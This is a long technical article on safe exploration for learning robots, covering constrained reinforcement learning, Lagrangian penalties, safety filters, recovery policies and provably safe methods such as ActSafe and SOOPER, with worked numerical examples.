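| Tactile finger (Pape and colleagues) | Change in skills | At most 14 minutes of movement per 100 episodes | Short episodes, few commands | Stuck finger, worn sensors |
| Sawyer arm (Bechtle and colleagues) | Model uncertainty, plus a task | At most 8 attempts per run | None described | None |
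| Shadow hand (Huang and colleagues) | Prediction error, plus a task | 21 minutes per run | Penalty for hard impacts | None; the "breakages" were simulated by a rule |
| Franka arm and Jackal vehicle (Yu and colleagues) | Information about physical quantities, plus a task | Six trials per setting | Training in simulation first | Toppled stacks; crashes with other methods |

None of these studies reports that curiosity wrecked a robot. This is encouraging but weak evidence that curiosity is safe, because most of the robots had protection and few explored for long. Even if all 40 or so attempts by the curious Sawyer arm passed without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 7% per attempt, since at that rate 40 attempts would all pass without an accident about one time in twenty. The same calculation for the iCub's 22,000 moves gives a limit of about one accident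 in 7,000 moves. But that limit applies only to an iCub with MoBeE, and we can't use it to estimate how long the robot's cables would have lasted without MoBeE.

The studies were also not designed to measure damage. Pape and colleagues mention the stuck finger because it explains a bump in a graph, and the worn sensors because they had to explain why they left out most of the data channels. Other teams may not have mentioned similar problems that did not affect their results, and teams whose robots broke early may have had nothing to publish. Both omissions would make exploration look safer than it is.

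Other features of the record could make exploration look more dangerous than it is. Short experiments mostly cover the early period when a robot is clumsiest, so their accident rates may be higher than those of a robot that has practised for months. Research robots are often delicate, and an industrial arm might survive contact that would snap a cable in an iCub. Yu and colleagues deliberately tested their vehicle under difficult conditions. If the iCub's protective layer did make its limits more rewarding, an unprotected robot would be less drawn to them than the iCub's number of returns suggests.

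Wear makes it even harder to extrapolate from short experiments. A robot may have fewer accidents as it learns, but repeated collisions bring its gearbox closer to failure. Scaling up the results of a 12-hour experiment to a year of use would probably overestimate accidents caused by inexperience and underestimate failures caused by wear, and the published experiments don't show which error would be larger.

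## How can limits on harm be built into exploration?

Most of the robots that explored on real hardware had some protection, but each team designed it for a particular machine. A more general approach is to write the limit on harm into the learning problem itself. The standard way to do this is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the learner has a reward to maximize and a separate cost to keep under a budget, d:

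maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The cost might be 1 for every unsafe contact, added up over an episode. A robot can also have several costs, each with its own budget. For a curious robot, the reward can be the intrinsic reward, and the cost adds the penalty for harm that curiosity lacks, though somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that robots should learn what to do and what to avoid from separate scores. A score for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a score that counts collisions with people applies whatever the robot is making.

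### A penalty that adjusts itself

The simplest way to use a cost is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose in advance. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned a high reward but incurred enormous costs. When the penalty was 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward, like the robot hand that learned to avoid all contact.

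*Lagrangian methods* adjust the penalty during training. The robot learns from its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ (lambda), the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the price changes:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α · (average cost − d))

Here α sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

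Suppose the harm budget d is 1 per round, the step size α is 0.1, and the robot can take two routes. The reckless route earns a reward of 10 and causes 5 units of harm, and the careful one earns 6 and causes 0.5. The two are equally good when λ, the penalty per unit of harm, is about 0.89. Since λ starts at 0, the robot begins with the reckless route, and each reckless round raises λ by 0.4. After three rounds, λ is 1.2 and the robot switches to the careful route. It is now under budget, so λ falls by 0.05 a round until the reckless route scores higher again. The robot settles into a cycle of one reckless round and eight careful ones. Harm over the cycle averages exactly 1 per round, but every ninth round causes five times the budget.

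A real learner changes more gradually, but similar swings are common. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that harm oscillated or overshot the limit in a majority of the environments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues built. The paper's method, borrowed from control engineering, reduced the problem by adjusting the penalty for harm in response to the current excess as well as the accumulated excess.

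The theory behind the method mostly doesn't cover this period. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adjustable penalty gives the same solution as the original problem if at least one policy stays strictly under budget. But *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that learning is only guaranteed to reach that solution in the limit of infinite data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that a robot may break its limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need additional safeguards.

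Learning new skills makes it harder to keep a robot within its limit. In one of the tests by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. A curious robot should keep discovering new behaviour, so its cost would probably outpace the multiplier repeatedly.

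Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimization, calculates a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and harm, then makes the most rewarding change that keeps the estimated harm within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If the robot is already over the limit and no such change exists, the method makes a change aimed only at reducing harm.

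Even this method can exceed the budget, because the estimates come from the old policy. Achiam and colleagues prove that

new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how far the policy can change, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that one step of the new policy could cause in any state. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee allows an excess of 140 over a budget of 1. The actual excess was much smaller in their tests, and in the simplest ones the cost followed the limit almost exactly.

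The method did less well in Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues averaged results over 18 simulated tasks and scaled them so that an agent with no limit scored 1 on every measure:

| Method | Reward at the end | Cost over budget at the end | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (an algorithm called PPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

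By the end of training, agents using the multiplier almost met the limit on harm. Over the whole of training, though, they caused about a quarter as much harm as the unrestricted agent, some of it allowed by the limit, and they earned three quarters less reward. Constrained policy optimization should have kept closer to the limit throughout, but to the researchers' surprise, it exceeded the limit by much more.

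### A scrape in every episode or a crash in every hundred

Suppose d is 1 and two robots explore the same workshop. One scrapes its arm once in every episode, at a cost of 1. The other has a 1% chance per episode of a crash with a cost of 100, and otherwise does no damage. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so both robots stay within the limit. After 100 episodes, the first robot has scraped its arm 100 times, while the second has a 63% chance of having crashed at least once.

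A Lagrange multiplier also works badly for the second robot. If the robot estimates its average harm from 20 episodes, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes a crash. When none does, the robot appears to be well under the limit, so the method lowers the penalty for crashing.

Other kinds of limit can separate the two robots. Ray and colleagues describe versions that restrict the probability of a high cost or the average over the worst outcomes:

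| Limit | Robot that scrapes | Robot that may crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode at most 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes at most 1 | Passes (1) | Fails (20) |
| At most a 0.1% chance of a cost of 100 or more | Passes (0%) | Fails (1%) |
| Cost never above 1 at any step | Passes | Fails |
| No cost at all | Fails | Fails |

A limit on every step works only if it applies to the actual cost, but some methods limit the *expected* cost in each state. If the second robot takes its whole risk in one step, such as a jump over a gap, the expected cost of that step is 1, so these methods still allow the jump.

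The designer could also give scrapes a budget of 1 and crashes a separate budget of zero. But no policy can go below a budget of zero, so the usual guarantee for the multiplier no longer applies. The multiplier for crashes would rise after every crash and never fall. More importantly, the first crash would already have broken the limit, so a robot that must never crash can't learn to avoid crashes only by having them. It needs some knowledge of danger before it starts.

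### Filters that change an action before it happens

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the motors. If the robot could still avoid harm after taking the action, the filter lets it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it, often with an action from a *backup policy*, a cautious policy trained beforehand.

The check has to cover more than the next moment. A cart moving along a track at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid a collision. The filter therefore needs a *safe set*, the states that can be shown to be safe from what is currently known. In this example, those are the states from which the cart can still stop in time.

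In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. Its task was either to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls, or to drive quickly around a circle inside a square of walls. One filter used a neural network to judge whether the car was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop.

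The filter that simulated the stop prevented every violation in five training runs of each task. The neural network allowed some violations, but fewer than constrained policy optimization or ordinary training that ended an episode after a violation. The filtered cars finished with rewards at least as high as those of the others. On the circle, the car with the simulated stop also learned much faster, because it spent less time driving into walls.

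*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference comes from how much a filter blocks. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the robot's final performance, but a perfect filter changes an action only when that action would make harm unavoidable. A filter that stops a robot hand 5 cm from every object would prevent all damage from contact, but the hand would never learn to pick anything up.

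The proof applies only partly to curious robots. A perfect filter keeps the robot safe whatever learning algorithm it uses. But the performance result assumes that a given action in a given state always earns the same reward, whereas an intrinsic reward fades with experience. Both results also assume that the robot's body and surroundings don't change. If worn brakes slow the cart by only 0.8 metres per second every second, it needs 2.5 metres to stop, and a filter that still allows for 2 metres will act too late.

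Building a good filter takes a lot of knowledge. Oh and colleagues trained the backup policy in a simulator and knew that a stationary car was safe, but a walking robot can't always stop safely mid-step. They also note that the exact method of calculating the safe set doesn't scale beyond six continuous variables, such as positions and speeds. A seven-jointed arm has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint.

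The robot may also fail to learn which actions are dangerous, because the filter always corrects them. In simulated navigation tests, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a filter did much worse once the filter was removed. A policy trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward could reach its goal without the filter. The overrides can also distract a curious robot, as may have happened when the iCub kept returning to its limits.

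### A second policy that takes over

Engineers often can't write down what is dangerous, especially when a robot sees the world through a camera. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore trained a danger detector from examples. Their method works as follows:

1. People collect examples of the robot breaking its safety rules, such as hitting an obstacle. The examples do not have to show the task.
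2. A neural network learns to estimate the risk of a future violation from each state and action, and a recovery policy learns to reduce that risk.
3. During training, the task policy proposes an action. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. Both policies and the detector continue to learn from what happens.

The risk estimate gives less weight to violations further in the future. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the risk by 0.8, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 0.3. A certain collision five steps away has an estimated risk of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the estimate is 0.26, and the task policy stays in control. If the collision is only 50% likely, the recovery policy does not take over until two steps before. A lower threshold gives the recovery policy more time to act but interrupts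 more harmless actions.

When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's training data must still include the action it proposed, along with what happened next. Otherwise the task policy might keep proposing the same action, because it would not learn that the action leads to an interruption. Without this record, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations. In six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They also tested a da Vinci surgical research robot, an expensive machine with delicate arms. It had to use camera images to move the tip of an instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The ratio on this task was about three times better, over three runs per method. The robot still had some violations, so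 the results are evidence that the method improves the trade-off between successes and violations, but not that it is safe.

Most of the benefit came from learning about danger beforehand. In a simulated task where an arm had to remove a block without toppling others, the researchers normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps that included violations. The method still worked well with 1,000 but got worse with fewer. They collected the examples by steering robots towards obstacles or adding random movements near the blocks. This is acceptable with plastic obstacles, but it would not be an acceptable way to collect examples of a robot hitting a person.

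In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The system had usually detected the danger, but the robot could not get out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues see this as encouraging, because the detector could alert a person instead. That would help only if the person had time to react, and a robot taking 20 actions a second completes five in a quarter of a second.

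A detector is likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which a novelty bonus rewards a curious robot for seeking. For example, a detector trained on collisions may give no warning about a hot stove. The study did not test this problem.

### Exploring only where return is possible

Another approach lets the robot explore freely as long as it can get back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a policy safe at level δ if the robot, when recalled at a random moment, could return home with probability at least δ. This δ is unrelated to the one that limits policy changes.

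They define safety for policies rather than places because the number of visits matters. A path with a 2% chance of trapping the robot may be acceptable once, but over fifty trips the chance rises to 64%. They also require the robot to know how to get back. Suppose a robot drops into a room with two exits, one leading home and one leading to a pit, and it doesn't know which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has to guess and will find it only half the time.

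At each step, their algorithm updates its beliefs about the surroundings and finds the best way home. It then chooses the exploration plan with the highest bonus among those that keep the chance of return above δ. Finding out exactly which policies are safe can take an impractical amount of computation, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It may therefore reject some safe plans.

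Moldovan and Abbeel tested this with a simulated rover on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
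| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did under even the strictest setting in the table. Requiring a 100% chance of return stopped it from exploring at all. The results come from one area of Mars, but they show that a safety limit can improve exploration when mistakes are permanent.

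Unlike many robots, the rover started with a height map from a satellite and could see terrain before driving onto it. At the 98% level, the computer also took about six seconds to choose each step, which would be far too slow for a robot hand that receives 20 commands a second.

*Leave no Trace* applies the same idea without a map. Several networks estimate how well the robot's reset policy could return it to the start after each proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over before the robot acts. When the reset policy fails repeatedly, the robot requests a manual reset.

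In a simulated pushing task, this method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another task, where a simulated running robot could fall off a cliff, the method reduced manual resets by a factor of about ten and the robot earned a higher reward. More cautious settings generally led to fewer resets, but in a small grid world they could stop the agent from exploring enough to finish its task.

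With this method, a robot can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

A robot can also do harm without losing its ability to return, for example by knocking someone over and then driving home. In another simulated rover test, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) found that neither avoiding unsafe states nor being able to return was enough on its own. Ray and colleagues add that a ban on irreversible actions rules out good actions as well as bad ones. For example, a kitchen robot that followed the ban strictly could not crack an egg.

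### Training in simulation or on the robot

All these methods depend on learning what is dangerous, and robots can do this in a simulator without physical damage. Simulators also provide far more experience than real-world training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trained pairs of competing robots in 8,192 simulations at once, with safety filters switched on. Even at real-time speed, that many simulations would provide almost a year of experience in an hour.

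The main argument for learning on the real robot is that simulators leave things out. Ray and colleagues expect interactions with people to be especially hard to simulate, which they think will push more training into the real world. A robot that learns in the real world can also adapt when its surroundings change, according to As and colleagues.

Recent work often combines the two, as Yu and colleagues did with their arm and vehicle. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy from a simulator or existing data and return to it when real exploration looks too risky. They tested their method in simulation and on real hardware.

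For a curious robot, this combination has a weakness that none of these studies tested. After training in simulation, the robot's dynamics model already predicts whatever the simulator got right. In the real world, its largest prediction errors will tend to come from whatever the simulator got wrong, and curiosity based on prediction error will lead the robot to explore those things. A filter trained in the same simulator is likely to be wrong about them too. If the simulated table was smooth and the real one has a sticky patch, curiosity will draw the robot's hand to the patch, where the filter still predicts that the hand will slide freely.

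## Can a robot be guaranteed to stay safe while it is still learning?

Researchers have proved safety guarantees for robots that are still learning, but only when the robot starts with at least one safe policy and some reliable knowledge of how its surroundings behave. In each of these proofs, the robot keeps a set of dynamics models that all fit its data so far, and it explores only with policies that would be safe under every model in the set.

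Suppose a cart must be able to stop within 4 metres, and its designers know only that its brakes produce a deceleration, a, of between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s². From a speed v, the cart needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Even with the weakest plausible brakes (a = 0.5), it can stop in time from 2 metres per second, so its safe set contains every speed up to 2. A test at that speed narrows the range for a to between 0.9 and 1.1. The weakest plausible value is now 0.9, which extends the safe set to about 2.7 metres per second.

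A cart that used the average estimate (a = 1) could have started at 2.8 metres per second. If its brakes had been the weakest possible, it would have needed 8 metres to stop.

Curiosity is useful here because the safe set grows only when uncertainty shrinks. A cart that always drove slowly would be safe but would learn little about its brakes, so it could never establish that a higher speed was safe. Rewarding the robot for reducing epistemic uncertainty encourages it to run the most informative tests that the safe set allows.

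### Tuning a few settings safely

The idea comes from safe Bayesian optimization, a way of tuning a machine by trial and error without trying dangerous settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applied its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, to robots. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives a forecast, μ, for every setting, along with a margin of error, σ, that is small near settings already tried and larger further away. If a safety score of zero or more is acceptable, a setting joins the safe set when

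μ − β · σ ≥ 0

where β sets how cautious the test is. With β = 2, a setting with a forecast of 3 and a margin of 1 passes, because 3 − 2 = 1. A more distant setting with the same forecast and a margin of 2 fails, because 3 − 4 = −1. It can pass later if trials nearby reduce its margin to 1.5 or less.

SafeOpt tries only settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. If its assumptions hold, there is a high probability that every setting it tries is safe. According to As and colleagues, such methods have worked well on real systems but are hard to scale beyond a few settings. They suit a simple feedback controller with three settings, but not a neural network with many thousands.

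### ActSafe: explore first, do the task later

ActSafe, the algorithm that As and colleagues proposed, applies the same reasoning to whole policies. It learns a dynamics model with a forecast and a margin of error for each part of the state. A model f counts as plausible if it stays within the margins for every state and action:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β · σ(s, a)

The algorithm then works as follows:

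1. The robot starts with a set of policies known to be safe.
2. For each policy in the set, the algorithm finds the plausible model under which that policy would cause the most harm. Call this worst-case harm P.
3. It adds a new policy if P + D ≤ d for some policy already in the set. Here d is the harm budget, and D is a limit on how much extra harm the difference between the two policies could cause.
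4. The robot runs the safe policy whose predicted path has the most epistemic uncertainty, and updates its model with the results.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and looks for the safe policy that does the task best.

Suppose the harm budget is 10, a familiar policy has a worst-case harm of 6, and a bolder policy could cause up to 5 more. The bolder policy's worst-case total is 11, which exceeds the budget, so it is not in the safe set. If running the familiar policy rules out the models that predict the most harm and reduces its worst-case harm to 4, the bolder policy's total falls to 9. The bolder policy is then in the safe set, although the robot has never tried it.

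Write J(π, f) for the expected harm of policy π in one episode when the dynamics are f, and f* for the true dynamics. As and colleagues prove that

Pr( J(πₙ, f*) ≤ d for every episode n ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the robot never runs a policy whose expected harm is over budget. This is much stronger than a 95% chance for each episode, which would leave less than a 1% chance of completing 100 independent episodes without a breach. But the limit applies to average harm, so a single episode can still exceed it.

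There is also a proof that ActSafe eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The bound on how long this takes contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound shows that exploration can finish, but it is of little use for planning an experiment.

The full safe set is hard to compute for a robot with continuous movements, so the practical version of ActSafe searches directly for policies whose worst-case harm stays within a set limit. In two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, it explored for ten episodes without causing any measured harm. A version that planned with only the average model was unsafe, as was OPAX, a curious learner with no safety limit. ActSafe's caution reduced its reward in the pendulum task.

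As and colleagues also tested a neural-network version of ActSafe that learned from camera images in Safety Gym. It broke the safety limit much less than three other methods, including constrained policy optimization. One competing method, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but caused much more harm. In tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did far better than a version without curiosity and exceeded the limit only once.

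### SOOPER: let the backup policy finish the episode

ActSafe makes no promise about how well the robot does its task while it is exploring. SOOPER, the method from Wendl and colleagues, combines the two. It runs an ambitious policy that pursues both the task and new information, with a cautious backup policy ready to take over. Before each action, it checks whether

harm so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

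Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future harm if the robot took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for the rest of the episode. The factor γᵗ gives later harm less weight. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy acts instead.

Finding the worst plausible model for every action would take too much computation, so Q uses the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step. Suppose the budget is 15 units of harm, the robot has already caused 9, and the average model predicts another 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 4, the total is 16, which is over budget, so the backup policy takes over. If more data reduce the penalty to 1, the total is 13 and the same action can go ahead.

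The ambitious policy trains in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the backup policy would take over. The final reward is a deliberately low estimate of what the backup policy would have collected from there. The ambitious policy can therefore collect more reward by finding a better route that doesn't trigger a takeover. In simulated tests of this feature, the backup policy took over less often as training went on.

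The safety theorem has the same form as the one for ActSafe, with π̄ₙ standing for the combination of the two policies in episode n:

Pr( J(π̄ₙ, f*) ≤ d for every episode n ) ≥ 1 − δ

Wendl and colleagues also limit the total reward the robot loses by not having the best policy from the start. Over N episodes, this loss grows roughly with √N, multiplied by a term that depends on how much there is to learn. If that term stayed constant, running 100 times as many episodes would multiply the total loss by only 10, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth.

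SOOPER stayed within the safety limit in all five simulated tasks used to test it, although the dynamics differed from those the backup policy had trained on. It earned about as much reward as, or more than, any other method that stayed within the limit. The comparison included SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and two standard methods with no safety guarantee during learning. In a separate test, a hand-written backup policy that only braked also kept the robot within its limit, but the robot learned more slowly. A backup policy that encodes some knowledge of the task can guide the robot to useful states as well as keep it safe.

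### Sampling models instead of searching for the worst one

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a limited number of plausible models at random and require the policy to be safe under every one of them. Before each episode, their algorithm trims the sampled models to fit the latest data. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

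- Its expected harm is at most d − Δ under every sampled model, where Δ is a safety margin.
- The total uncertainty along its predicted path is at least a set amount.

The second condition replaces a curiosity bonus. Suppose one safe policy has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 2, while another has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 5. With a bonus of 0.5 per unit of uncertainty, the first policy scores higher, 11 to 10.5. With a bonus of 1, the second scores higher, 13 to 12, so the choice depends on a weight that the designer has to tune. If the rule instead requires an uncertainty of at least 2, the robot can take the policy with the higher reward, because it will still learn enough from it. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the minimum.

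The designer still has to choose the required amount of uncertainty. In theory, a poor choice can make learning slower or less complete, but it can't make the robot less safe.

The safety proof is short. With enough samples, at least one model, f′, is probably very close to the true dynamics. The margin Δ is large enough to cover the remaining difference between them, so

J(π, f*) ≤ J(π, f′) + Δ ≤ (d − Δ) + Δ = d

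Vignola and colleagues prove that this holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that no sampled model is close enough, and the other covers the chance that the margins of error are wrong. With δ = 0.05, the probability is at least 90%.

In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, the method stayed within its limit in every episode over five runs and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the limit only on the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also learned faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. A neural-network version stayed within its limit in five further simulated tasks, with 25 runs each.

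### The race car

Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both tested their methods on a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind a group of tyres without hitting them. Cameras tracked the car, but delays in the tracking and the motors made it hard to control, so the learner also received several past readings and commands.

The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at 2 metres per second had four times the cost of one at 1 metre per second. Vignola and colleagues set the budget at 15, enough to allow light contact with the tyres.

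| Method | Source of the starting knowledge | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Simulator | 5 | Reward roughly doubled; within the limit throughout |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | 25,000 steps of real driving | 5 | Reward improved; within the limit throughout |
| Sampled models (Vignola and colleagues) | 25,000 steps of real driving | 3 | Reward improved; within the limit throughout |
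| Average only (Vignola and colleagues) | The same real driving | 3 | Higher costs during training |

The last two rows are the most informative because the two versions started with the same data and differed only in whether they were pessimistic. This comparison suggests that pessimism reduced harm on a real machine, not just in a simulator.

Three runs is a small sample, though, and a low average cost is weak evidence about rare crashes. Vignola and colleagues ran 75 episodes in each run, or 225 in total. Even if none had included a severe crash, the true rate of such crashes could be as high as about 1.3% per episode. The research groups also overlap, so no independent group has yet confirmed the results on another machine.

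### Why the robot needs a safe start

If the cart's brakes might not work at all, no speed is safe, so the cart can't make its first test. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, show that safe learning can start from one known safe way of controlling the system, and point out that it can't start without one. Vignola and colleagues require at least one policy that would be safe, with some margin, under every model plausible at the start.

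The neural-network version of ActSafe got this starting knowledge from 200,000 steps of practice during which the researchers did not penalize unsafe behaviour. A robot taking 20 actions a second would need almost three hours for this. As and colleagues argue that a robot could practise under supervision, which is reasonable for a light machine in an empty room. With a heavy arm, this practice might be the most dangerous part of the experiment, and the guarantee would not cover it.

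The race car's 25,000 steps of real driving took about ten minutes. Vignola and colleagues collected their data with a policy that was already safe but not very good. Wendl and colleagues used a policy from a simulator, so the safety of their data collection depended on the simulator.

A robot arm on a table can often start safely by staying still, but it learns almost nothing that way. It would have to begin with small movements and gradually make larger ones. A drone in the air can't start by staying inactive, because it falls if its motors stop.

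### How smooth does the world have to be?

A robot can judge a policy it has never tried only if similar actions have similar results. The proofs express this with a number, B, which limits how complicated the dynamics can be compared with the smooth functions that the Gaussian process expects. In the version by Vignola and colleagues, B helps to set the width of the margins of error:

β = B + √( 2 · (G + 1 + ln(m/δ)) )

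where G is the most information the data so far could contain and m is the number of variables in the state. If G is 4, m is 1 and δ is 0.05, the square root comes to 4. An engineer who believes that B is 2 will use margins of 6σ. If B is really 10, the proof requires 14σ, and the robot may treat a dangerous policy as safe.

According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it currently seems impossible to derive the bound B from the kind of knowledge engineers realistically have. A value that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, while one that is far too high can stop exploration altogether. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) likewise notes that SafeOpt has no formal guarantee if engineers merely guess B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody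 can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if they depend on such a bound.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues are more optimistic. They consider some knowledge of smoothness a reasonable minimum for safe learning, and suggest overestimating it when in doubt, though this slows exploration. Whether this works probably depends on the starting policy. Wide margins are workable for a robot that starts far below its harm limit, but they may rule out every new policy for one that starts close to it.

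Other researchers try to avoid guessing B. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data, while *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. LoSBO instead replaces B with limits on the noise and on how quickly the outcome can change. Engineers may find these limits easier to understand, but the second can be about as hard to estimate as B. These methods all tune settings, so they do not directly repair the proofs for whole policies.

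B also affects how many models the sampling method needs. For a state with four variables and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 8,900 models if B is 2 and more than 200 trillion if B is 4. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments. They found that far fewer models than the formula requires were enough in practice, but their theorem doesn't cover numbers that small.

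Touch is especially difficult because contact forces change abruptly. If a robot's hand has moved only through empty air, a model that assumes smooth changes could predict with high confidence that the next centimetre will be empty too.

### Noise, wear and resets

The theorems for all three methods assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve. In simulation, SOOPER still met its limits when Wendl and colleagues tested it with a different kind of noise, which shifted each command by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. They did not test rare, large shocks, such as a person bumping into the robot.

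The proofs also assume that the dynamics never change. In its theoretical form, ActSafe keeps only the models that have fitted all the data so far and never restores one it has discarded. If wear on the cart's brakes later makes a discarded model correct, the algorithm will go on planning without it.

Another assumption is that the robot knows how much harm each action does in each state. Wendl and colleagues show how to extend their proof to a robot that has to learn this, by using the high end of the estimated range of harm. The robot still needs reliable measurements of harm to learn from, such as those from the cameras that tracked the race car.

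Finally, the three methods work in episodes, so someone has to put the robot back at the start. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are hard to provide in practice. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method learns to estimate the probability that each way of controlling the system will keep it safe and the probability that it will end where a reset is possible. It then explores only where the low end of both estimates is acceptable. They give the example of a chemical reactor that an operator can reset early in a batch but not after an irreversible reaction. They tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional system.

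*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not require resets. The robot always has a plan that would return it to a known safe region under every plausible model, but it does not have to go back before exploring further. It heads for a state that looks informative under one of the models. If it reaches that state, it collects data there, and if it ends up somewhere else, the error shows that the model was wrong.

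Their guarantee is also stricter than a limit on average harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot obeys its limits at every moment:

Pr( x(k) ∈ X for every step k ) ≥ 1 − δ

where x(k) is the state at step k and X is the set of allowed states. In return, the method needs a known region where the robot can remain indefinitely, a limit on the size of every disturbance, and a value for B. Prajapat and colleagues tested it on car-racing and drone-flying tasks.

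### Safe behaviour the robot can't reach

Suppose a legged robot stands 1 metre from a gap that is 1 metre wide. A jump of less than 1 metre lands on the near side and a jump of more than 2 metres clears the gap, but anything in between ends in a fall. If the robot starts with short hops and gradually lengthens them, its safe set (the jumps it has shown to be safe) will stop growing at 1 metre. Jumps of more than 2 metres are also safe, but the robot can't establish this by gradually extending what it already does.

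The guarantees of good performance don't cover safe policies that the robot can't reach through a series of safe expansions. As and colleagues compare their robot only with policies it can reach this way, and Vignola and colleagues use a similar restriction. Prajapat and colleagues explain that a robot can't discover the remaining safe policies without trying policies that might be unsafe. A robot can therefore finish exploring, with a valid proof that it has done well, while a much better policy remains untried.

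Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER approaches the best safe policy without this restriction. However, they assume that the backup policy can meet the safety limit while acting randomly enough to have some chance of trying every possible action. For the legged robot, this would mean occasionally jumping into the gap, which is acceptable only if falls are rare or minor enough to stay within the limit.

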